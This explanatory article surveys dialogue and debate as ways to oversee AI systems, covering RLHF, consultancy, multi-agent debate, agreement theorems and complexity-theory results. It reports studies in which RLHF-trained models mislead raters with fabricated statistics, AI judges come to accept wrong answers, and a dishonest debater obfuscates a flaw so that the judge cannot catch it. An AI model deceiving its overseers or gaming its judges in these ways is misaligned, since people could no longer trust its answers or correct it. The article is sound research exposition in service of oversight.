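# Dialogue and debate as methods for improving AI oversight

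## The oversight problem and the kinds of exchange proposed for it

Dialogue and debate are methods for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose answers are hard to check. In a dialogue, the supervisor can ask what supports a claim and assess the reply, rather than judging a single finished answer alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Most of the research since then concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

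### How judgements become rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers train it further on judgements of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers start with a model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences, usually by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a separate "reward model" to predict what people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more of what scored well. DeepMind used RLHF in 2022 to train Sparrow, an early dialogue assistant.

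Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) saves money by replacing some or all of the human raters with an AI model. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a single preference at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI. His rule of thumb is that AI judgements are less noisy than human ones but more biased. Bias is the greater worry in training because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a model can learn and exploit a consistent error.

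*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater with limited time approves it, and what score an automatic stand-in for the rater gives it during training. Developers want correct answers, but training raises the score. When a high score doesn't require a correct answer, a model can score better by exploiting errors made by the rater or the stand-in instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

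One of their test questions asked about the effect of redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read. The options were (A) that it could improve the publications overall and (B) that it would bring publishers more money. The model chose B, which is wrong. Before RLHF, it defended B with a muddled argument in which publishers spend subscription money that they no longer collect. After RLHF, it defended B with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including one reporting a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated, and even a real gain to the British economy would not show that publishers earn more. The rater still approved the answer, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". If that verdict had been used as a reward, the model would have learned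 to write more answers of this kind.

The example was not an isolated case. Wen and colleagues gave 35 hired evaluators three minutes for each reading question and ten students ten minutes for each programming problem. RLHF raised approval by 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, using a reward model trained on general chat preferences, and by 14.3 points on the programming problems, using a different reward, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% in reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

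AI judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. The judge's pass rate climbed from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. Simple accounting shows how large such a gap can get. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then

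p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f,

and the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

p − a = (1 − a)f − am,

which can never exceed 1 − a. Training pushes f towards 1, and the gap grows until it nears that ceiling. In this experiment the ceiling was about 0.79 and the gap reached 0.735. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose, by suppressing the model's written reasoning. With reasoning restored the model was usually right, and the gap fell to around 0.1. The exposure is worst, then, on tasks where the model is often wrong.

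Zhou also found that requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the model's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this method only guarantees that the judge will accept wrong answers no more often than it gets the problem wrong itself, so the guarantee is very weak on problems the judge cannot solve.

### Supervising a model that knows more

Scalable oversight addresses those problems through supervision that stays reliable when the AI system knows or can do more than its supervisor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) count labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision, and look for methods that keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Models have already reached that level on some tasks. Chess and Go programs beat the best human players,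 and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that language models now rival the best people in fields where a program can check the answer. Models lag in fields that are harder to check, such as creative writing and experimental design.

A method for questions whose answers nobody can check is hard to test, because nobody can tell whether it worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed a lot of medical research, but also a lot of debunked research and social media. The test is whether a group of people with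 no medical training can get only sound advice from it without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in ways that later studies often follow. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and questions with known answers replaced the experts. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the hope is that a method that raises non-experts to expert level would also raise experts beyond that level. Sandwiching cannot test this extrapolation.

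Much of this research uses the reading test QuALITY, which is also the source of the open-access question. It consists of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read each text in full and write questions with four options. Some annotators then read the whole text without a time limit and confirmed that each question had one right answer. Others saw the text for only 40 seconds, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and had 5 more seconds to choose. The "hard" subset contains the questions that most of these hurried readers got wrong, about half of the 6,737. Careful readers matched the answer key 93.5% of the time. The test suits oversight research because the right answer is known and a person who has not read the story is unlikely to find it.

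Researchers can put the judge at a disadvantage in different ways, and the choice affects what a result means. In a hidden-text task, the judge cannot read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where judges saw only arguments and short quotations that the software had verified as genuine. Other experiments hide nothing but use a less able judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic as well as on hidden texts, because they expect future AI systems to have greater skill than people, not just more information.

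Exchanges more easily look useful on hidden-text tasks, where the judge cannot read the source passage, because debaters can help just by quoting the relevant sentence. A judge who can see the whole problem and still cannot solve it needs help with the reasoning. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens once the judge can see the passage, and infer that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

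### The forms of exchange

The table shows how six forms of exchange would apply to the open-access question. The judge sees quotations from the text and, except in hidden-text versions, the text itself.

| Form | Who speaks | Who decides | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning an assistant | A person asks, one assistant replies | The person | The replies to the questions |
| Consultancy | One consultant, for whom chance picks A or B; the judge may ask questions | The judge, between A and B | The case for one option |
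| Open consultancy | One consultant, which picks A or B itself; the judge may ask questions | The judge, between A and B | The case for the option the consultant prefers |
| Single critique | A proposer answers, a critic comments once | The judge, on whether the answer is right | The answer and one assessment of it |
| Proposer-critic debate | A proposer and a critic, over one or more rounds | The judge, on whether the answer is right | The answer and the arguments about it |
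| Debate with assigned sides | Two debaters, one for A and one for B | The judge, between A and B | The case for each option |

Bowman and colleagues tried having people question an assistant. Someone unsure about open-access funding might ask for the passage behind answer B, or rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes. The assistant has no side to defend, but a doubt that never occurs to the person may never come up.

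In consultancy, the assistant is assigned an answer to defend. A consultant assigned B has to argue that publishers will gain, even if it would otherwise say something else. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a judge hears from one untrustworthy speaker and cannot check what it says. They point out that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time, whereas a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. This makes debate look better in the comparison, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

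In open consultancy, which Kenton's team credits to Fabien Roger, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for instead of being assigned one at random. It argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so the judge faces the mistakes a real assistant would make. This makes open consultancy the fairer comparison for measuring what a second speaker adds. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also uses open consultancy in its experiments, either alone or with an added intervention.

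A single critique is the smallest way to add that second voice. The proposer answers B and cites the billions involved, a critic replies that the money goes to national economies, and the judge marks B right or wrong. Because the judge assesses one answer instead of choosing from a list of options, the method also suits work such as writing a program.

In proposer-critic debate, the proposer and critic respond to each other over several rounds. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both speak simultaneously in each round, without seeing what the other will say. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) set the rewards so that one side's gain is the other's loss. They sample the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic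 gets 0.25. The critic therefore gains as much by persuading the judge to reject a correct answer as a wrong one, and the only safeguard is the judge's ability to tell them apart.

In a debate with assigned sides, one debater always argues for answer A and the other for answer B. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time. The judge and the debaters then took turns, with the judge commenting and stating how probable each answer seemed, until the judge chose to stop. Assigning sides guarantees an advocate for the right answer, but also one for the wrong answer, even when neither debater would have chosen it. Kenton's 2024 team therefore tried a compromise called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it.

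### Three uses of an exchange

People who write about "debate" may have quite different purposes in mind, and evidence for one does not automatically support another.

An exchange can help a judge reach a verdict, as when a reader wants to know whether to believe answer B. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) places this use at deployment, where a person often has to accept or reject one model's answer, and notes that the situation has the structure of consultancy. The measure of success here is how often the person decides correctly.

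The judge's verdict can also serve as a reward for training. Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe a plan in which debaters learn by reinforcement from the judge's confidence in their answer, and the judge may decline to give a confident verdict if neither side makes a good case. Judging is harder in training than in a one-off decision because the speakers adapt to whatever the judge rewards, so a judge who does well on today's transcripts may do badly on those that training produces. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable while the second only withholds a reward. Experiments that prompt models to debate without training them on the result leave this use largely untested. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this limitation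 in their own 2024 results and added that the theory behind debate offers guarantees only for debaters that have finished training against the judge.

Lastly, a model can use an exchange to improve its own answer. Several copies discuss the open-access question, revise their views and take a vote. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although it usually has no judge. Kenton's 2024 paper cites a finding that this method does no better on reasoning problems than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Even when it raises a model's score, the gain is not evidence that a weaker supervisor could have told the right answer from the wrong one.

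## Why several turns might give more reliable answers than one

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, gives the fullest early argument for supervising AI through conversation. The team chose conversation as Sparrow's task partly to gain experience towards having people use dialogue to judge what AI systems do. Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored the 2018 debate proposal, was on the team.

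Glaese and colleagues note that reviewers, including themselves, easily misjudge a single piece of behaviour by missing details or misreading text. They hypothesise that discussing the behaviour, either among several people or with an AI system, gives someone a chance to catch the mistake. They illustrate this with one example, edited from their own discussion on the messaging service Slack.

### The Sparrow team's example

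A user trying to trick Sparrow into bad behaviour asked for help finding a boyfriend, then asked for someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it could not feel love. It added that the user was looking for a man and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher asked the others whether this was a good reply.

A second researcher objected that Sparrow's reply assumed the user was a woman. A third disagreed, because the reply assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said. The second researcher withdrew the objection. A fourth then noticed that the reply did not make clear that Sparrow has no gender, so "clearly not a male" could suggest that Sparrow was female. Glaese and colleagues concluded that the reply did not break the rule they had first considered but might break another.

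The team would have faulted the reply for something Sparrow had not done if the discussion had stopped after the first objection, and would have missed the real flaw if it had stopped after the correction. In making the correction, the third researcher also said that Sparrow "explicitly says it doesn't know the gender", but the printed transcript contains no such statement. The second researcher accepted the correction without checking all of it, though the conclusion did not depend on the unsupported claim.

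The four researchers also had advantages that a supervisor of a more capable AI system would lack. They wanted the same thing, knew the rules and could read the whole transcript. Glaese and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable dialogue agents could supply the corrections instead. They expect the same need to arise with cited evidence, where it may take a second source to show that the first is out of context.

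Glaese and colleagues argue that dialogue for supervision needs both adversarial and cooperative behaviour. In adversarial dialogue, of which debate is the main example, AI agents point out flaws in each other's statements. In cooperative dialogue, a person and an agent work out together what each means. It is hard to get both from one set of incentives. A debater that gains only by winning has no reason to clear up an ambiguity that favours its side, while a helpful partner may not search hard for faults in its own answer. The researchers on Slack did both without any special arrangement, but Glaese and colleagues left open how to combine the two in AI systems.

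Several turns might give more reliable answers than one because people in conversation ask what someone meant, correct errors, and say how sure they are. Each of these improves answers only under certain conditions, which simple calculations can make precise.

### Asking what was meant

Suppose someone asks an assistant to check the figures in a report. There is a 70% chance that they want the arithmetic checked and a 30% chance that they want the figures compared with their sources. An assistant that guesses the likelier reading is right 70% of the time. If it asks a clarifying question and always gets a reliable reply, it is right every time. If a wrong guess wastes an hour, guessing wastes 18 minutes on average (30% of an hour), so asking is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

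Replies are not always reliable, because people misunderstand questions or have not decided what they want. Let r be the chance that the reply names the intended reading, and assume that r is at least one half and the same for both readings. An assistant that follows the reply is right with probability r, while one that ignores it is right with probability 0.7. The value of the question is

max(0, r − 0.7).

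The question adds 20 percentage points at r = 0.9, or 12 minutes in the example, but nothing at r = 0.7. In that case, even a reply that points to the less likely reading only makes the two readings equally probable, so the assistant does no better than if it had kept its first guess.

Asking can also make an assistant less accurate if it trusts the replies too much. If r is actually 0.5 and the assistant treats the replies as reliable, it is right only half the time. This matters more when the roles are reversed and a supervisor asks an AI system what it meant by an earlier answer, because a system with a reason to mislead can pick whichever meaning makes that answer look right. Clarifying questions, unlike looking for errors, therefore depend on the cooperation of whoever answers them.

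Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with Large Language Models*, tested the cooperative case. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on examples of answering clear questions directly and asking for clarification of vague ones before answering. It answered more accurately than a baseline that could not ask. However, such questions only resolve doubt about what a person wants, so an assistant that understands the request can still have its facts wrong.

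### Correcting errors

A reviewer who fixes some wrong answers will usually spoil some right ones too. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for a model that revises its own answers, and the same accounting applies to any reviewer. For a given question, let x be the chance that the current answer is right, k the chance that a right answer survives review, and g the chance that review fixes a wrong one. After one round, the chance of a right answer is

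xk + (1 − x)g.

Review therefore helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, that is, if (1 − x)g is greater than x(1 − k).

A reviewer can be four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one and still not improve accuracy. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a reviewer who fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones will fix eight and spoil eight, so accuracy stays at 80%. With the same reviewer, answers that start at 50% accuracy rise to 65% after one round, while answers that start at 95% fall to 87.5%. If these rates stay the same, further rounds bring both towards 80%. The more accurate the original answers are, the fewer right answers a reviewer with the same fix rate can spoil without lowering accuracy.

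Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that discussion alone may not help when the reviewers are copies of one model. In their mathematical model of multi-agent debate, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and adds one to that weight whenever it sees an agent choose that answer. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong one a weight of 2, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same beliefs. On average three are right and two are wrong, so its weights become 6 and 4 and its chance of being right is still 60%. A particular discussion may move the agent towards the right answer or away from it, but its average chance of being right across many discussions stays the same.

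Their experiments fit this result. Across seven tests, a majority vote among five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9%, while the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8%. For Llama3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best debate set-up 69.9%. These experiments show that exchanging answers is not enough to make a group of similar models more accurate, but they don't test supervision because they had no separate judge.

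The proof assumes that agents count answers without assessing the arguments for them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this assessment to the same mathematical model. If the agents' own critiques favour the right answer on average, their beliefs drift towards it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the result by Choi and colleagues alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that the next round goes better if some response already fits the truth closely. In both cases, improvement depends on listeners responding more strongly to good answers than to bad ones. Scalable oversight is meant to help supervisors who cannot tell good answers from bad ones, so the theory leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

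### Saying how sure one is

Two advisers may both recommend option A when one is 55% sure and the other is 95% sure, and a listener who hears only their choices cannot tell the difference. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which losing this information leads to worse decisions. Alice sees the first and third of three random bits, and Bob sees the second. The first bit is the strongest clue to the right action, and the meaning of each later bit depends on the ones before it. If Alice and Bob announce only the action they prefer, every message repeats what the first bit suggested, and in one case their final choice differs from the best choice given all three bits a quarter of the time. If they announce exact probabilities instead, each message sums up all the evidence so far, and after three messages they have used everything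 they know.

This works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues describe two common distortions with the formula

reported probability = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½),

where p is what the speaker's evidence supports and q is what the previous speaker said. A value of c above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ means that the speaker leans towards the previous opinion regardless of the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, the previous speaker said 80%, c is 1.5 and λ is 0.5. The speaker then reports 80%. The next listener hears what sounds like strong independent support, although most of it comes from overconfidence and imitation.

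They then tested language models on small mazes. Two models each saw a map with half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. For three of the four models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging proposed moves, or worse. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program to correct the probabilities, using 100 mazes with known solutions. After four rounds, the corrected probabilities had at least doubled the success rate for every model.

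Some of that gain had little to do with better communication. The right move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time, and for the model GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left did about as well as the correction program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule. Longer messages were not necessarily more useful either. When the researchers let two of the models pass on their full responses, including their reasoning, success fell almost to zero. GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, so the problem was in using what the other model had written.

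Listeners also have to use the confidence that others express. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Bahrami and colleagues (2010), who found that people make better joint decisions when they can tell each other how uncertain they are. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of others' ratings. They also started each discussion with a more varied set of answers, to raise the chance that one of them was right. Their methods beat both ordinary multi-agent debate and majority voting on six question-answering tests. The average stayed the same in Choi and colleagues' analysis, but it changes in this one because answers that are more likely to be right carry more weight.

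### Reaching agreement through conversation

A branch of economics and computer science studies what happens when people with different evidence repeatedly tell each other their opinions. These exchanges can help people combine their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob both start out thinking that a claim has an even chance of being true. Alice then finds evidence that makes it 70% likely (odds of 7 to 3), and Bob finds separate evidence that makes it 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1). If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 28 to 3, or about 90%. Alice says 70%, Bob combines this with his own evidence and says 90%, and Alice can work out from his answer how strong his evidence must be. They agree on 90%, although neither has described any evidence.

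If two people read the same study and each conclude that a claim is 70% likely to be true, their joint answer should still be 70%. Someone who mistook the shared study for two independent ones would multiply the odds and get about 84%. Agreement between two copies of an AI model raises the same problem, because the copies learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest, perfectly rational people who begin with the same probabilities for everything cannot "agree to disagree", even if they then learn different things. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on, their estimates must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if such people take turns announcing their estimates and revising them, they will eventually agree, as long as the number of possible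 states of the world is finite.

Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked whether the conversation would take too long to be practical. Two people need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of how much they know. Aaronson also pointed out that this is far from ordinary conversation. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%, she should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%.

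Nobody reasons this perfectly, and Aaronson's method for imitating such reasoning on a computer is far too slow to use. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. In its example, a doctor and a medical prediction model take turns stating the probability that a patient has a condition. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model is conversation-calibrated if, among all the cases where the doctor has just said 40% and the model now says 70%, about 70% of the patients turn out to have the condition. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

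Under this condition, the two reach agreement about as fast as Aaronson's ideal reasoners. When a calibrated speaker changes the previous estimate, the average squared error falls by the average square of the change. If the two are still more than ε apart in a share δ of cases, each round cuts the error by at least δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. Agreement within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases therefore takes at most 1,000 rounds. Actual conversations may be much shorter, and longer ones improve accuracy more.

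Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for making any prediction model meet the condition, whoever it talks to. No such method exists for the doctor, whose calibration remains an assumption. The method requires the true outcome to become known after each case, just as the correction program for the mazes needed known solutions. This requirement is reasonable for many medical predictions. For questions that nobody can check, calibration would have to carry over from easier questions, and the theorem does not guarantee that.

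### Agreement is not the same as truth

Two people can also agree on a poor answer. Aaronson notes that if both ignored their evidence and said 50%, they would agree before exchanging any messages. Careful reasoners can also get stuck at 50%. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes a case in which Alice and Bob each see one random bit and want to know whether the two bits differ. Neither bit alone helps answer the question, so both estimate 50% and the conversation ends, even though they would have known the answer if they had told each other their bits.

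Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement does bring accuracy when the two sets of evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Alice's and Bob's bits are the opposite, since each is useless without the other. Many hard questions are partly like this. For example, a step in a proof may look fine until someone compares it with a definition given twenty pages earlier.

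*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that holds however the evidence is distributed. Once two ideal reasoners agree, their predictions are at least about as accurate as those of the best linear formula that uses all the evidence either of them has. The paper also gives the most direct theoretical argument for several turns over one. It describes a case in which the best predictions all follow simple linear formulas, yet no way of combining the two parties' first predictions can match the best prediction from their pooled evidence. In such cases, asking two advisers once and averaging their answers loses information.

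Agreement is also less useful when the parties exchange only recommendations. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that when two agents tell each other only which action they expect to be best, the value of their agreement can shrink exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires. People using ordinary language can avoid this problem by giving their reasons as well as their conclusions. Alice and Bob, for example, need only one sentence each to solve the puzzle of the two bits. However, the reasons people give can be convincing even when they are false.

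### Conversation as an opportunity to persuade

The theorems on agreement assume honest speakers. An AI system that has learned to win approval may use each further turn to make a wrong answer more convincing. In the open-access example, the model supported its answer with fabricated economic figures. A reader who asked for the source might have exposed the fabrication, or might have received an invented reference that was just as convincing. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that there are many kinds of deceptive argument to detect, and that AI systems may use different kinds from those people know from talking to each other.

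Debate is one response to this problem, because it gives a second speaker a reason to expose the first. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a related idea in which a person consults several AI advisers, each with its own aims. The advisers need not be direct opponents, as debaters are. The main condition is that some weighted average of their aims comes close to what the person wants. Suppose a doctor consults several medical models, each of which aims for good treatment but favors the drugs of the company that paid for it. If every relevant company has a model, these preferences cancel out in the average. Collina and colleagues proved that the doctor can then do as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could have led the doctor to the best decision.

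The condition fails when the advisers share a bias. If every company earns more when doctors prescribe something, no average of the companies' aims will favour prescribing nothing. The proof also assumes that the doctor knows how each adviser will behave in conversation and draws the right conclusions from what it says. In another version, the doctor tries all the advisers and then uses only the best one, but this requires a way to measure how good their advice was.

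Even an honest partner can have too much influence. People may defer to an assistant because it writes fluently and never seems to hesitate, and later experiments with users measured how often they do so. One remedy is for people to write down their own answer before they see the assistant's. A similar rule made Zhou's AI judge far less likely to accept wrong answers, but writing an answer first gives people little protection when they have no idea what the answer is. Glaese and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that people often hold on to strong beliefs despite good evidence against them.

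Deference to the assistant is hard to spot because it can raise a person's score. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. If the person always gives in, their accuracy rises to 80%, and researchers who compared only their accuracy before and after the conversation would conclude that it helped. Yet the person would have caught none of the assistant's mistakes. To show that conversation improves oversight, researchers also have to compare the person's final accuracy with the assistant's, and count how often people reject the assistant's wrong answers and keep its right ones.

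## Mathematical results on what debate can achieve

Whereas the theorems on agreement apply to honest speakers, mathematical work on debate assumes that each speaker wants only to win, and examines which questions a judge can still settle by listening to both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei began this work in *AI safety via debate* (2018) by treating debate as a game with fixed rules.

### The 2018 proposal

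Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debate is needed only for training, because once the systems play well, a user can take the opening answer and skip the rest.

Papers on the subject usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. In one example, they debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice isn't allowed to switch her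 answer to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was already a good enough reply to her original answer of Alaska.

A complete case for one destination would cover every point for and against every alternative. The debaters instead follow a single line of argument through these points, and each steers it to where the opponent is weakest. If a strong opponent loses on the line it chose, that is evidence that it would have lost on the others too.

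The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues consider this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical framework for studying it. Besides a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the 2018 paper's main support for the claim was an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

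### What a limited judge can settle

In the analogy, a computer program replaces the human judge. It runs in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Work that grows like 2ⁿ doubles with every extra symbol and soon becomes impractical. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The table shows how the range of problems the judge can decide grows with the information it receives.

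| What the judge hears | Problems the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | P: problems that a program can solve in polynomial time | Do these numbers add up to 500? |
| One argument | NP: problems where every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time | Does this huge number have a factor below a given limit? (The argument names the factor.) |
| An argument and one reply | Σ₂P: problems about whether some proposal survives every possible reply | Is there a plan to which nobody can find a fatal objection? |
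| A debate whose length may grow polynomially | PSPACE: problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Which player wins a game of Go with a limit on turns, if both play perfectly? |

Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to the second row, because a model can learn to produce answers that the judge could not have found but can check. The theorem concerns the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. Go shows why this is plausible, since a novice who cannot assess a champion's opening move can still watch two champions play the game out and count the score.

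Irving and colleagues take the analogy to PSPACE to mean that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit how capable a well-supervised system can be. They do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### A disputed sum

A debate can save the judge a lot of work. For example, suppose Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,300, when the correct sum is 51,200. The judge has time to add two figures and look up one entry, but not to add the whole list.

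Alice must state a total for each half of the list, say 25,700 and 25,600, and the judge checks that these add up to 51,300. Since her overall total is wrong, at least one of the two half totals must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. The dispute shrinks to 512 numbers, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single entry, which Alice says is 150. The judge looks it up and finds 50. The judge has done ten small additions and one check instead of 1,023 additions. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given the true figure every time, and Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

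Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in a very large range, with the judge testing only one number at the end. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the range, so a range of a billion numbers would need only 30 rounds.

The method assumes optimal play, which here means Bob must know which half is wrong. If he guessed, he would have an even chance of following the error each round and would reach the false entry about once in 1,024 debates.

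The judge must also answer the small question at the end correctly. A judge who misreads one of 1,024 entries is 99.9% accurate, but if Alice knows which entry, she can put her error there and win every time.

Finally, the dispute must split into parts that together settle it, and the debaters must not be able to lie about the underlying facts. They can't lie about the list because the judge can look at it. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

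### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes, who had been working on rules for debate with Paul Christiano, described a serious weakness of debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent cannot say which part is false, even when both debaters know that one part is.

Suppose Alice claims that a number of about 600 digits is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can use the Miller-Rabin test, a quick calculation, to show that the number has factors, but the test does not find them, and nobody knows a fast method that would. Alice argues that a number with factors must have one no larger than its square root, divides the range up to the square root into ten intervals, and claims that each one contains no factor. Nine of these claims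 are true. Bob has to pick the false one but has no way to identify it, so he guesses, and Alice splits the interval he chose into ten again. After about 300 rounds the debate reaches a single number, which almost certainly is not a factor, and Alice wins.

In this case a judge could run the Miller-Rabin test, but other questions may have no such shortcut. Rejecting every long argument in which Bob cannot find a flaw would not help either, because it would also reject every correct long argument.

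In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's empirical work, which suggests that trained debaters could learn to obfuscate too. Irving considers the scalable oversight experiments since Barnes's work too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Cross-examination and doubly-efficient debate

Cross-examination, which UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) credits to Barnes and Christiano, addresses a simpler trick, in which a debater uses a vague word in one sense to defend one step and in another sense to defend the next. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what came later, so it cannot adjust its answers to suit the current argument. In effect, Alice has to commit in advance to an answer for every question Bob might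 ask. This does not help with the 600-digit number, because every copy of Alice would give the same answer, that the interval contains no factor.

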